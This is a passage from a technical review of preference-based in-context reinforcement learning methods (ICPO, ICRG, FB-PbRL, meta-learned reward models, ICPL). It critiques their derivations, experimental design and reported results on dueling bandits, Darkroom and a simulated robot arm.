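The published derivation of ICPO contains several inconsistencies. The main text defines the policy's objective with the penalty KL(μ‖π), where μ is the reference policy, while the appendix uses KL(π‖μ). Only the appendix version leads to the formula that the method relies on,

π(a) = μ(a) exp(A(a)/β) / Z

With the penalty in the main text, the solution is instead

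π(a) = β μ(a) / (c − A(a))

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) notes the same difference between the two penalties. For two actions with scores of 1 and 0, a uniform reference and β = 1, the first formula gives the better action 73% and the second 71%. With scores of 5 and 0, they give 99% and 91%. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to a family of penalties including both of these, points out that log Z cancels from the loss only for the penalty in the appendix. The final ICPO loss follows from the appendix version, so the mistake in the main text does not affect the algorithm.

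The next error is that the paper prints log π(a) / log μ(a) where the derivation needs log(π(a)/μ(a)). Implementing the printed formula would reverse the training, raising the probability of rejected actions. Suppose there are five actions, μ is uniform, and the network gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.1. The difference between the two actions' terms should be log 6, or about 1.8, but the printed formula gives −1.1 because log μ is negative. The final loss has the correct sign, so this is probably a typesetting mistake.

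The weight λ does not come from the derivation. Dong and colleagues add it deliberately, for much the same reason as Hejna and colleagues did, to stop the policy from giving probability to actions that are in neither position. With λ below 1, the predicted chances that a beats b and that b beats a no longer add up to 1, so the loss is no longer a Bradley–Terry likelihood. The effect on the policy can be moderate. For example, if two actions' scores differ by 2, with β = 1 and unlimited labels, the policy chooses the better action with probability 88% under the original loss and 93% with λ = 0.5.

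In Darkroom, the researchers applied λ to the rejected action, and lower values worked better. On a robot-arm task they applied it to the preferred action, and higher values worked better. They leave open which action a designer should weight. However,

β [log π(a⁺) − λ log π(a⁻)] = βλ [(1/λ) log π(a⁺) − log π(a⁻)]

so weighting the rejected action by 0.5 is the same as weighting the preferred action by 2 and halving β. The open question is really about how to set β and λ together.

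For the robot arm, where actions are continuous, log π is again minus the squared distance from the network's chosen action m, up to constants. The appendix drops λ partway through this derivation and arrives at squared distances, although the stated loss uses plain ones. Suppose the rejected action is 0 and the preferred action is 1. With squared distances and no λ, training increases m² − (m − 1)² = 2m − 1. This keeps growing as m passes 1, so training on labels that all agree pushes the action further and further past the preferred one. With plain distances, the quantity stops growing at m = 1. If λ = 0.5 stays in the squared version, the best m is 2, which is finite but still overshoots. Reproducing the robot-arm results would require knowing which version the code used.

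### ICRG: from one label to a reward for every step

In-Context Reward Generation, or ICRG, handles trajectory labels by turning them into estimated rewards. Its first network, r̂(s, a | D), reads a labelled pair of trajectories and assigns a reward to any state and action. It minimises

loss = −Σ log logistic(Σₕ r̂(sₕ⁺, aₕ⁺ | D) − Σₕ r̂(sₕ⁻, aₕ⁻ | D))

where the outer sum runs over training pairs and the inner sums over the steps of the winning and losing trajectories. This is the usual reward-model loss with a context added. ICRG then writes the estimated reward beside every recorded step and trains a second model, the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), on the result.

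Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, designed DIT for data with rewards but no expert actions. DIT imitates the recorded actions and gives the better ones more weight:

loss = −Σ w log π(aₕ | sₕ, D), with w = exp(Â(sₕ, aₕ)/η)

Here Â estimates the action's advantage under the behaviour policy, which collected the data, and η controls how strongly the weights differ. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 has 2.7 times the weight of an average action, and one with an advantage of −1 has 0.37 times the weight. In each state, the ideal policy is proportional to the behaviour policy times exp(A/η). DIT can therefore favour good actions in the data, but it can't find actions that never occur there.

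Dong, Guo and colleagues prove that this reweighting improves on the behaviour policy if the advantages are small enough. With their discount factor of 0.8 and advantages that vary by a similar amount in every state, the bound guarantees an improvement when a typical advantage is below about η/8. The weights then differ from 1 by only about 13%, so the guarantee covers only mild corrections. In experiments with two navigation tasks and two robot tasks, DIT did better than the same network trained without the reweighting and often came close to DPT.

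The advantage estimates come from two further transformers, one for Q and one for V. At step h, each reads the earlier steps of the trajectory together with the discounted return that followed each of them, and predicts the return G from step h onwards. But these inputs almost contain the answer, because

Gₕ₋₁ = rₕ₋₁ + γGₕ

In Darkroom most rewards are 0, so a network can usually compute Gₕ by dividing the previous return by 0.8. If both networks did this, their predictions would be equal and every estimated advantage would be close to 0. The 2026 version, as printed, includes Gₕ among the inputs. The gains over the unweighted network in the 2025 experiments suggest that the estimates contained some useful information, but with this design they could easily contain very little.

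In the new task with its goal in column 8, row 9, ICRG takes four steps:

1. It receives two trajectories from the task and a label for the better one.
2. It receives a third trajectory with states and actions, but no label or rewards.
3. The reward network reads the labelled pair and estimates a reward for each of the 100 steps in the third trajectory.
4. The DIT policy reads the third trajectory with these estimates, and then chooses an action at each step of a new episode.

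Rewards fitted to comparisons contain an unknown constant, but it does no harm here because it raises Q and V by the same amount and cancels out of the advantage. Their scale matters more, since doubling the estimated rewards turns a weight of 2.7 into 7.4. An overconfident reward network therefore makes DIT concentrate on a few actions.

### When the context contains the answer

DPT chooses its query state separately from the context, but the formulas for ICPO score a comparison that is already in the context. A network could look up the state there and copy the labeled winner. This would bring the training loss close to zero without any inference about the goal, and the network would have no basis for an answer in a square that the context doesn't include.

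Whether ICPO's network can do this depends on the order of its inputs. Dong and colleagues use causal masking, so each position in the sequence can read only earlier ones. The mask hides the label if the network makes its prediction for step h from the previous steps and the current state, but not if it reads the whole context before the query state, as it does in a new task. In the paper's formulas, the network receives the whole context, and the paper describes no separate set of comparisons for scoring.

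Masking does not help ICRG's reward network, because the network reads both trajectories in full, through one module for the winner and another for the loser, before it scores a step. It could give 1 to any step in the winner and −1 to any step in the loser, which would rank every training pair correctly in any task. ICRG's early stopping on held-out data would not detect the problem either, because looking up a step works just as well in a context the network has never seen.

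Such rewards would be of little use to DIT because they are constant along each trajectory. No recorded action would look better than the others, so DIT would just imitate both trajectories. In the robot-arm task, ICRG clearly outperformed the policies that had collected its low- and medium-quality contexts, which suggests that its reward network learned more than constant rewards. DIT's policy loss has the same weakness, since the action to predict is also in the context. The transformer could reduce the loss by copying that action whatever its weight, and the weights would then make no difference.

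Scoring the reward network on a different pair from the one in its context would rule out copying. This would have been a simple change, because each training task had thousands of labelled pairs. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this for a model of people's preferences between pieces of text. Its transformer reads several comparisons by one type of person and predicts that type's choice on a separate pair. The same arrangement would test whether one labelled pair from a new task lets ICRG's reward network rank other pairs from that task.

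## How preference-only transformers perform on unseen tasks

Dong and colleagues tested their transformers on dueling bandits, Darkroom and a simulated robot arm that must move its hand to a target. In each test, the network read a fixed set of comparisons from a new task and then acted without further feedback. The researchers scored its behaviour with the hidden reward.

| | Dueling bandits | Darkroom | Robot arm |
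|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tasks | 100,000 | 80 goals | 45 targets |
| Test tasks | New random problems | 20 other goals | 5 other targets |
| Steps | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Possible actions | 20 options | 5 moves | Continuous movements |
| Main rivals | Double Thompson Sampling | DPT, DP²T | DPT, DP²T, SAC |

The test tasks are new in a narrow sense. In Darkroom and on the robot arm, they differ from the training tasks only in where the goal is, and nearly every Darkroom test goal is next to a training goal. The arm task comes from *Meta-World* (2019). In its hardest test of adaptation, ML45, models train on 45 kinds of manipulation and are tested on five other kinds. Dong and colleagues also trained on 45 tasks and tested on five, but these differed only in target position within a single kind of task. The standard version of this single-task test, ML1, has 50 training positions and 50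 held-out ones.

Dong and colleagues plot their results instead of tabulating them, describe them in words such as "comparable" and "outperforms", and don't state how many separately trained networks each result averages. This makes it hard to judge how large or reliable the differences are.

### Dueling bandits

Each option has ten numerical features, which are the same in every problem. Ten random weights define each problem, and an option's expected reward is the weighted sum of its features. A Bradley–Terry judge compares options by these expected rewards. The pretraining data contain 200 random pairs from each of the 100,000 problems, for a total of 20 million labels.

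The labels are very noisy because the options' expected rewards are close together. With the paper's settings, an option's expected reward has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the better option in a random pair is preferred only about 59% of the time.

In a test problem, ICPO picks the option it assigns the highest probability of being best and pairs it with a random one. Dong and colleagues compared it with Double Thompson Sampling (Wu and Liu, 2016) using three kinds of context: pairs drawn uniformly at random, pairs drawn with unequal random probabilities, and pairs chosen by Double Thompson Sampling. ICPO's regret fell considerably faster with all three, although its pretraining data contained only the first kind.

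However, Double Thompson Sampling is a weak baseline here. It estimates a separate win probability for each of the 190 possible pairs, and 200 labels provide only about one per pair. ICPO can learn from the pretraining problems that the same features determine the rewards in every problem. Lee and colleagues found that DPT adapts to this kind of unstated structure when given rewards, and ICPO seems to do the same with preferences. Measuring how well ICPO uses the labels would require comparing it with an algorithm that knows the features and fits ten weights to the 200 labels. Even an ideal algorithm would remain quite uncertain, since 200 random comparisons remove only about half of the initial variance in each weight.

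The measure of regret also suits ICPO because it counts only the better of the two chosen options, so the random second option adds no regret. Yue and colleagues' original measure counts both. Under that measure, a learner that always paired the best option with a random one would incur about 0.14 regret per round, however long it played.

### Darkroom

Dong and colleagues prepared Darkroom contexts of low, medium and high quality, using policies that earned about 20%, 40% and 80% of the best possible return. Of the three transformers tested, only DPT receives rewards, and only ICPO is trained without optimal actions.

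With per-step preferences, ICPO did about as well as DP²T at every context quality. Both almost always clearly outperformed the policies that had collected the contexts. DPT did best overall, but the two preference methods matched it when context quality was high.

ICPO and DP²T had similar results and read the same kind of context, which is good evidence that preferences can replace optimal actions as training targets. But the preference labels came from a judge with access to the optimal advantage of every action, so training still required a judge that could recognise the best action, even though no one had to write it down.

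The tie with DPT is less informative. The best possible return in Darkroom averages about 94, so a policy that earns 80% of it spends about 75 of its 100 steps on the goal square. The per-step contexts also include actions from a random policy, but the path should still stay close to the goal. A network could identify the goal from the most visited square, without using rewards or preferences. In poorer contexts, where the feedback should matter more, DPT's access to rewards and optimal actions gave it an advantage.

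Darkroom episodes appear to continue after the agent reaches the goal, although Dong and colleagues write that they end there, with a reward of 1. The researchers' example of AI labelling has trajectories with 68 and 71 visits to the goal, so the agent evidently keeps earning rewards there, as it does in Dong and colleagues' 2025 paper on DIT. If episodes ended at the goal and rewards weren't discounted, every route that arrived in time would earn the same return. A step away from the goal would then usually be as good as a step towards it, and most per-step labels would be random.

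### The weight on rejected actions

Dong and colleagues varied ICPO's weight λ in Darkroom and on the robot arm, using contexts of all three qualities. In both tasks, returns improved when the preferred action had relatively more weight.

It is therefore unclear how much the rejected actions contribute. If their weight falls to zero, the loss only trains the network to give preferred actions a high probability, which is a form of imitation. Imitating preferred actions could work well in these experiments because one action in each pair usually comes from a better policy. Hejna and colleagues included imitation of preferred segments as a baseline, and their contrastive method beat it. Dong and colleagues report no such baseline, so their results don't show whether ICPO learns much from comparing preferred actions with rejected ones.

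### The robot arm

On the robot arm, ICPO with per-step preferences consistently outperformed DP²T and DPT, even though DPT had rewards and optimal actions. Dong and colleagues suggest that action labels are harder to interpret and less informative in complex tasks with continuous actions.

Other explanations are possible. DPT's "optimal" actions came from SAC agents trained separately for each target. Two such agents may reach similar targets by different movements, and a network that averages their actions may do worse than either. ICPO also has an extra setting, λ, and Dong and colleagues don't say how they chose its value for the main results. If they used returns on the test targets, ICPO had an advantage over DPT. With only five test targets, even a small advantage could affect the comparison.

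The effort needed to produce the labels is another concern. The optimal advantages are unknown for the arm, so the researchers estimated them from a SAC agent trained to convergence on each target. The per-step judge was therefore an agent that had already solved the task, even for the test targets. This is acceptable for simulating an expert judge, but it means ICPO's success depends on very well-informed feedback.

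It is also unclear which reward produced the labels. The paper's appendix says the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, which would make returns negative. But it also describes policies that earn 20%, 40% and 80% of the trained agent's return, and if returns were negative, earning 20% would be better than earning the full amount. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) describes a built-in reward that runs from 0 to 10 per step, which fits the percentages better.

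The choice of reward greatly affects how noisy the labels are. Suppose the hand is 20 cm from the target and one action wastes a step. If the reward is minus the distance in metres, the wasted step lowers the return by 0.2, and a Bradley–Terry judge picks the better action only 55% of the time. If the reward is 5 at that position and 10 at the target, the wasted step lowers the return by 5, and the judge picks the better action 99% of the time.

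McLean and colleagues found that researchers had often compared results from different versions of Meta-World's rewards, which makes the comparisons invalid. The benchmark's usual measure is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds, but Dong and colleagues report total reward, so their results don't show how often the hand reached the target.

### Could the robot see the target?

The appendix says that the agent observes the target position, which raises the most serious doubt about the arm results. If so, the network didn't need the preferences to identify the task. It could have learned during pretraining to move the hand to whatever position the input specified, then done the same for a new target while ignoring the context.

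Tests of adaptation normally hide the target's position. ML1 leaves it out of the observation so that agents must find the target by trial and error. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), a paper on in-context reinforcement learning, masks the goal position for the same reason, and *METTA* (2026) still describes masking as standard for ML1.

The appendix may be wrong. Dong and colleagues say that their task comes from ML1, so their software may have hidden the target. In their 2025 paper, they also list the target's coordinates as part of the state, but they describe the task as picking up and placing an object, although it is named "reach". These descriptions are therefore not very reliable, and only the code can show whether the target was hidden.

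If the target is visible, ICPO's lead over DPT would show that comparing actions is a good way to train a controller for the arm, but not that a transformer can infer a new goal from preferences. The evidence for that would come from the bandit and Darkroom experiments.

An experimenter could check whether the network uses the context by giving it a context from one target and an observation that shows another. If the hand moves to the target in the observation, the network is ignoring the context.

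### Trajectory preferences

With trajectory preferences, ICRG consistently outperformed DP²T on the robot arm. It also clearly outperformed the policies that generated the low- and medium-quality contexts, but Dong and colleagues don't claim this for the high-quality ones. One would expect this pattern if ICRG adapted to the new target but couldn't match a strong policy, but also if it ignored the context and always performed at the same middling level.

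ICRG and DP²T both beat SAC agents trained on the test tasks for 1,000 episodes, while the transformers needed at most three recorded trajectories from each test task. This comparison shows how much pretraining can reduce the data needed for a new task, but it doesn't count the pretraining itself, which used data from SAC agents trained to convergence on 45 other targets.

Both methods did worse than those that used per-step preferences. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of trajectory labels. That is plausible, but the two settings differ in many other ways.

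| | Per-step setting | Trajectory setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories per pretraining task | 1,000 | 10,000, in 5,000 pairs |
| Labels per pretraining task | 100,000 in Darkroom, 150,000 for the arm | 5,000 |
| Labels in a test context | 100 in Darkroom, 150 for the arm | 1 |
| What the judge compares | Optimal advantage | Return |
| Pairs in Darkroom | Random policy against a better one | Same policy twice |
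| Pairs for the arm | Weak policy against a strong one | Two policies of medium strength |
| Next state | Follows the preferred action | Follows the recorded policy |
| Transformer in Darkroom | 6 layers of width 256 | 4 layers of width 32 |
| Transformer for the arm | 6 layers of width 256 | 8 layers of width 256 |

Several of these differences favour the per-step setting. On the arm, the strong policy in each pair earns 80% of the trained agent's return and the weak one 20% (or 30%, according to the main text). The preferred action will often be the strong policy's, so the learner could use the labels to imitate a good policy. In the trajectory setting, both policies earn about 50%, so neither is a particularly good policy to imitate.

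The per-step judge also steers the agent towards the goal. Suppose a Darkroom agent is in a different row and column from the goal. Two of its five moves bring it closer and two take it further away, so random moves make no progress on average. If the judge compares two random moves and the agent makes the preferred one, the agent gets about 0.3 squares closer per step on average. The resulting path therefore contains information about the goal that a random path would not.

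Trajectory labels in Darkroom have another source of noise, because each episode starts in a random square. If two equally skilled agents start 3 and 8 squares from the goal and both walk straight to it, their returns differ by 5. The judge prefers the one that started closer 99% of the time, although neither made a mistake. A per-step judge compares two actions from the same square, so differences in starting position don't add this noise to its labels.

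In Darkroom, the layers of the per-step transformer have about 4.7 million weights, compared with about 50,000 for the trajectory version. However, the trajectory setting has the advantage of ten times as many trajectories, and its network is somewhat larger on the arm.

DP²T provides the closest comparison of label types because it trains on optimal actions in both settings. Its weaker results with trajectory preferences therefore can't be due to the difference between ICPO and ICRG. But the number of labels, the choice of pairs and the paths still differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label type.

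### What a matched test would hold fixed

There is no natural way to convert a number of comparisons at individual states into an equivalent number of comparisons between trajectories. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) points out that learning from each type uses different feedback, and that neither problem reduces directly to the other. An experimenter therefore has to decide how many labels of one type to treat as equal to a given number of the other.

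One option is to match the number of answers. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does this for several kinds of feedback in a small decision problem. It draws the same number of random queries for each kind, measures how much of the space of possible rewards still fits the answers, and averages over 100 repetitions. Another option is to match the number of steps the judge has to watch, and a good study would do both.

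The data should also be the same for both label types. Ren and Xie's guarantee for trajectory preferences depends on coverage, so a difference in the recorded behaviour could look like a difference between labels. In Darkroom, an experimenter could build matched data as follows:

1. Run one policy twice from the same starting square, without letting any label affect its path.
2. Ask the judge once which of the two trajectories is better.
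3. At each recorded state, draw a second action from the same policy and ask the judge to compare it with the recorded action.
4. Leave the recorded path unchanged, whichever action the judge prefers.

When the starting square is shared and the moves are deterministic, comparing returns is the same as comparing summed optimal advantages. The two judges would therefore use the same standard, and the experimenter could make them equally reliable.

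The network and training method should also be the same for both types of label. Khorasani and colleagues' DFA would be a useful model because its loss accepts either type, although their experiments don't compare the two on matched data. With a context added, the same transformer could train on both. The test contexts should range from one label to a hundred or more for each type, so that one network doesn't get 100 labels while the other gets only one.

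Another control would replace the labels in the test contexts with random ones while keeping the states and actions. If performance hardly changed, the network would be getting its information from the recorded behaviour. Dong and colleagues don't report this control, which would be informative even without the rest of the matched test.

### Follow-up work

As of early December 2026, these experiments appear to have no published replication. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses the same split of 80 and 20 Darkroom goals, but its transformers learn from rewards. In one setting, it pretrains them only on random trajectories. A preference version of that setting would be a harder test, because the trajectories would contain less information about the goal.

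Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *PrefO2O*. They transfer preferences to new robot tasks without collecting new human labels, but they train a policy on each task instead of keeping the weights fixed.

A replication would not need unusual computing resources. Dong and colleagues ran all their experiments on a workstation with two graphics processors, using about 900 to 1,100 processor-hours in total. Hiding the arm's target and randomising the labels in the test contexts should add little computing time.

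## Other ways to reach a new task with few comparisons

ICPO and ICRG, the preference-only transformers of Dong and colleagues, learn in advance how to interpret comparisons, and only their input changes on a new task. Other methods learn in advance how the environment behaves, pretrain a reward model that is easy to adjust, or rely on what a language model already knows about writing reward functions. Most of these other methods then train at least one network on the new task, so they may need few comparisons but a lot of computation.

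### Learning the environment before the goal

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) pretrain on recordings without rewards or labels. The recordings show where actions lead, which doesn't depend on the goal, so one round of pretraining can serve every task for the same robot. Their method, FB-PbRL, uses *forward-backward (FB) representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021.

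These representations approximate the *successor measure*, the expected number of future visits to each state and action under a policy, with later visits discounted. Suppose that after some action a policy will make 6 discounted visits to square X and 4 to square Y. These counts can be used to compute the action's value under different rewards. The value is 6 if the reward is 1 per visit to X and 0 for Y, and 8 if it is 0 for X and 2 per visit to Y.

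A table of visit counts for every policy would be far too large, so two networks approximate it. Each outputs a list of 50 or 100 numbers, and

expected visits to (s′, a′) after (s, a) ≈ ρ(s′, a′) F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

where ρ is the share of the data at (s′, a′) and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The vector z represents a task. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding them up gives

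Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z, with z = the average of B(s, a) r(s, a) over the data

The policy for task z takes the action with the highest F · z. Finding z requires only an average if the rewards are known, but with preferences the learner has to find it from the labels.

To do this, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the backward features, r = B · ψ. Pretraining keeps these features roughly uncorrelated and on the same scale, which makes z equal to ψ. The Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison then becomes

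loss = −log logistic(z · (b⁺ − b⁻))

where b⁺ and b⁻ are the averages of B over the winning and losing segments. With the networks fixed, this is a logistic regression with at most 100 unknowns. It is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The paper describes this as learning without a reward model, but z does define a reward, B · z. The advantage is that this reward has far fewer numbers to fit than a neural network.

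Unlike this formula, the printed algorithm rescales z to a fixed length and uses cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Vectors of a fixed length don't form a convex set, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Cosine similarity also keeps the predicted preference below about 0.88 and the loss from any wrong label below about 2.1, which may help with noisy judges.

Pretraining uses a broad mixture of task vectors, so the networks may be inaccurate near the z that fits the labels. FB-PbRL therefore supplements the search with a million more training steps. Each step updates F and B on the recordings for the current z, adjusts B and z to fit the labels, and improves the policy.

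### How well FB-PbRL works

The main tests covered 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. For each robot, an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states had recorded 5 million steps. A scripted teacher then compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments for each task and labeled most of the nearly equal pairs as ties. The table gives each robot's average return over four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. The best rival is the highest-scoring of five other offline preference methods.

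| Robot | Best rival | Search for z only | Same networks, separately fitted reward | Full FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 714 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 338 | 69 | Not reported | 571 |

(The paper prints 345 for the cheetah's search-only average, but the four task scores average 424. It also gives 794 for the walker in a second comparison.)

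The fourth column shows a version in which Yang and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to the comparisons and used it to fine-tune the same pretrained networks. This version had about 70% of FB-PbRL's lead over the best rival on the cheetah and walker, and nearly 40% on the quadruped. On the cheetah and walker, pretraining on the environment therefore seems to contribute more to the gains than the new way of using the labels.

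Without fine-tuning, a separately fitted reward had a more obvious problem. On the walker's running and flipping tasks, its predictions clustered near the middle of the range, whether the true reward was high or low. A task vector computed from these predictions gave much lower returns than one computed from true rewards. This looks more like a poor fit than reward over-optimisation, as the paper calls it, because no policy had yet been trained to exploit the fitted reward. Long segments could be one cause. If steps in the winning segment score 0.05 higher on average, the gap over 200 steps is 10, and the model predicts the label with near certainty. The loss then provides little training signal for separating good steps from bad ones.

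The direct search also introduces error if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. When Yang and colleagues fitted such a sum to the true rewards, the mean squared error on the cheetah's walking task was 0.058, or a typical error of 0.24 on a reward between 0 and 1, although they call the errors extremely low. Fine-tuning can reduce this problem because it changes the features.

In a second experiment, competing methods received 10,000 true rewards per task, while FB-PbRL received 2,000 comparisons among 400 segments that contained 10,000 steps in total. FB-PbRL had the best average on the cheetah (645 against 626) and quadruped (826 against 619). But plain FB with true rewards did better on the walker (720 against 699), and another reward-based method did better in the maze (671 against 501). FB-PbRL also had a further million training steps, while the other methods only inferred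 the task from the rewards, so its higher scores don't show that comparisons are more informative than rewards.

In this second setting, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced the quadruped's return by only about 10%. FB-PbRL also beat the best competing method on the quadruped at a noise level of 20%. According to the appendix, a corrupted preference becomes either its opposite or a tie, so if the two are equally likely, 20% noise reverses only about 10% of clear preferences. As noise approached 50%, FB-PbRL's returns fell and its lead shrank.

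The data must also cover the goal. In the maze, the recordings include few visits to the bottom right room, and the full method scored 6 out of 1,000 on the task of reaching it.

### Human labels that contradict the reward

Yang and colleagues also used existing human labels for three robot-manipulation datasets. With 200 comparisons on a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and the best rival method 70%. The other two datasets, with 100 comparisons each, involved turning a pen in a robotic hand. On recordings of people, FB-PbRL scored 70 and a rival 76. On recordings of a policy trained to imitate those people, FB-PbRL scored 89 and a rival 75.

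The pen labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in the first dataset and 55% in the second. A learner can't infer the true reward from such labels in the usual way, yet the policies scored well on it. Their scores may be due mostly to the recorded behaviour, particularly since the researchers had added a component that pulls the policy towards recorded actions after the plain version failed on these tasks. People may also have judged qualities that correlate with success but that the reward doesn't measure segment by segment. Training on random labels would help to distinguish these explanations.

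### Reward models that adapt quickly

A different approach is to pretrain the reward model itself. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which looks for network weights that a few updates can adapt to any of the training tasks. For task i with labels Dᵢ, one update from the starting weights ψ gives

ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

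where L is the usual preference loss and α is the step size. MAML chooses ψ to minimise the sum of L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ) over all tasks, so it measures the loss after the update. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the loss before it. That would produce a poor compromise if one task were to open a window and another to close it, whereas MAML only needs a starting point from which a few labels lead to either reward.

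At a new task, the reward model starts from ψ and a policy starts from scratch. The policy trains in the environment, and at intervals the judge compares segments of its behaviour. After each batch of labels, the program resets the reward model to ψ and adapts it again using all the labels so far. Continuing from the previous weights worked less well.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a model on ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 variations each and 6,000 synthetic labels per variation. They then tested it on six other tasks, using 200 labels for closing a window or door and up to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Success rates were close to 100% on almost all six, with a twentieth of the labels used in the original PEBBLE experiments.

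Pretraining took 1.5 million labels and saves an average of about 15,500 per new task, so the method would have to learn nearly 100 new tasks before it reduced the total number of labels. This matters little if the old tasks already have rewards from which a program can generate labels, but it would be a serious drawback if people had to supply them. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection.

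Each task needed so few labels that a person could provide them. An expert user gave 36 to 100 labels on each of four tasks, in sessions that lasted 22 minutes to an hour, including time spent waiting for the policy to train. The user taught the robot to close a window, a task that PEBBLE failed to learn from the same number of labels. On the two Meta-World tasks, the pretrained reward also made questions easier to answer, because it led the robot to interact with objects early, so the clips looked different from each other. On a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 labels each, and performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the hidden reward.

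Results on a physical robot arm were weaker. After training in simulation with synthetic labels, the arm stopped on average about 6 cm from its target when reaching, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it left the block 6 or 19 cm away, depending on the target. All of these averages exceed the researchers' thresholds for success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies MAML to language models in a method called *Meta Reward Modeling*. The method treats each user as a task and learns a shared starting point that it can adapt to a user with a few of their comparisons. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead adapts the policy. Its agent chooses which trajectories to show the judge so that each answer reveals as much as possible about the task, while allowing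 for errors in the judge's answers.

Some recent reward models aim to work on a new task without new comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a stated reason to each preference. Its reward model, trained with 2,000 such labels on each of three Meta-World tasks, transferred better than two baselines to picking and placing an object. *Robometer* (2026) trains a vision-language model partly on comparisons of whole trajectories, across many tasks and robot bodies. The model estimates a robot's progress from video.

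### Reward functions written by a language model

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, have a language model write the reward function as code. Their method, In-Context Preference Learning, runs for five rounds:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes six reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each function and records a video of the result.
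3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The language model reads the two corresponding functions, along with data on how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes six new ones.

Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four more. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners brings the total to 49.

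The researchers tested ICPL on nine simulated robot tasks, using hidden task scores to simulate a person's choices. Volunteers then made the choices on five of those tasks, which are the ones in the table. Higher scores are better, but scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Best rival, 15,000 labels | 30 functions, no feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
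| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Shadow hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold. But on all five tasks, its language model without any feedback outperformed the competing methods with 15,000 labels. Most of the advantage comes from the model's knowledge of robots and its access to the task description, since the competing methods had to learn the goal entirely from comparisons.

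The third and fourth columns better show what the comparisons add. Simulated choices improved scores by 27% on average and human choices by about 18%, but the quadcopter's near-zero scores inflate both figures. Without it, the gains are 21% and 9%. Even the 9% may not be due to feedback, because the human trials used GPT-4o, while the no-feedback baseline comes from the simulated trials, which used an older GPT-4. Every score is also the best of five repeated experiments, which favours methods with variable results.

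In the most interesting test, which had no hidden reward, volunteers taught a humanoid to "jump like a real human". Without feedback, the robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer preferred a robot that tried to use both legs, even though it never left the ground. Later versions bent both legs and lowered the upper body before jumping. Yu and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that 17 of 20 other people preferred ICPL's result to the best one produced without feedback when shown a video of the two side by side. This shows that a person's choices can improve on the language model's first ideas, but a vote between two videos can't show how often they do. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained.

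### Adapting to a person

For some methods, the new task is a new person. For example, Lau and colleagues trained the single policy of their bandit method, the Preference Pretrained Transformer, offline with a loss that depends on the history of feedback. The policy can therefore adapt to a user without changing its weights.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains a transformer to predict people's choices and argues that adapting to unseen people from comparisons alone is fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only a transformer with one simplified attention layer. That layer averages the labelled examples and applies a fixed linear map, which cannot correct for the nonlinearity of the Bradley–Terry model for every person. The limitation comes from the network rather than the comparisons, because ordinary logistic regression can recover the person's reward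 weights from the same labels if there are enough of them and they cover all the features.

The paper's remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this raised accuracy on an unseen type of person from 69% to 88%. On real food choices by 42 people, it raised accuracy from 63% to 71% with 16 examples. Response times could also help robots learn from people, but scripted teachers don't normally provide them.

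### The methods side by side

The number of comparisons alone is a poor measure of how efficiently these methods learn, because ICPL also uses a description of the goal and ICRG can get information from the paths in its context. The studies also use different tasks and judges, so the label counts below can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Prior data | Weight updates at the new task | Environment access at the new task | Labels at the new task | Range shown |
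|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPO | 100,000 to 150,000 per-step labels per task in Darkroom and on the arm | None | Recorded steps only | 100 to 150 per-step preferences | New goals in one grid or for one arm; new bandit problems |
| ICRG | 5,000 trajectory labels per task | None | Up to three recorded trajectories | One trajectory preference | New goals in one grid or for one arm |
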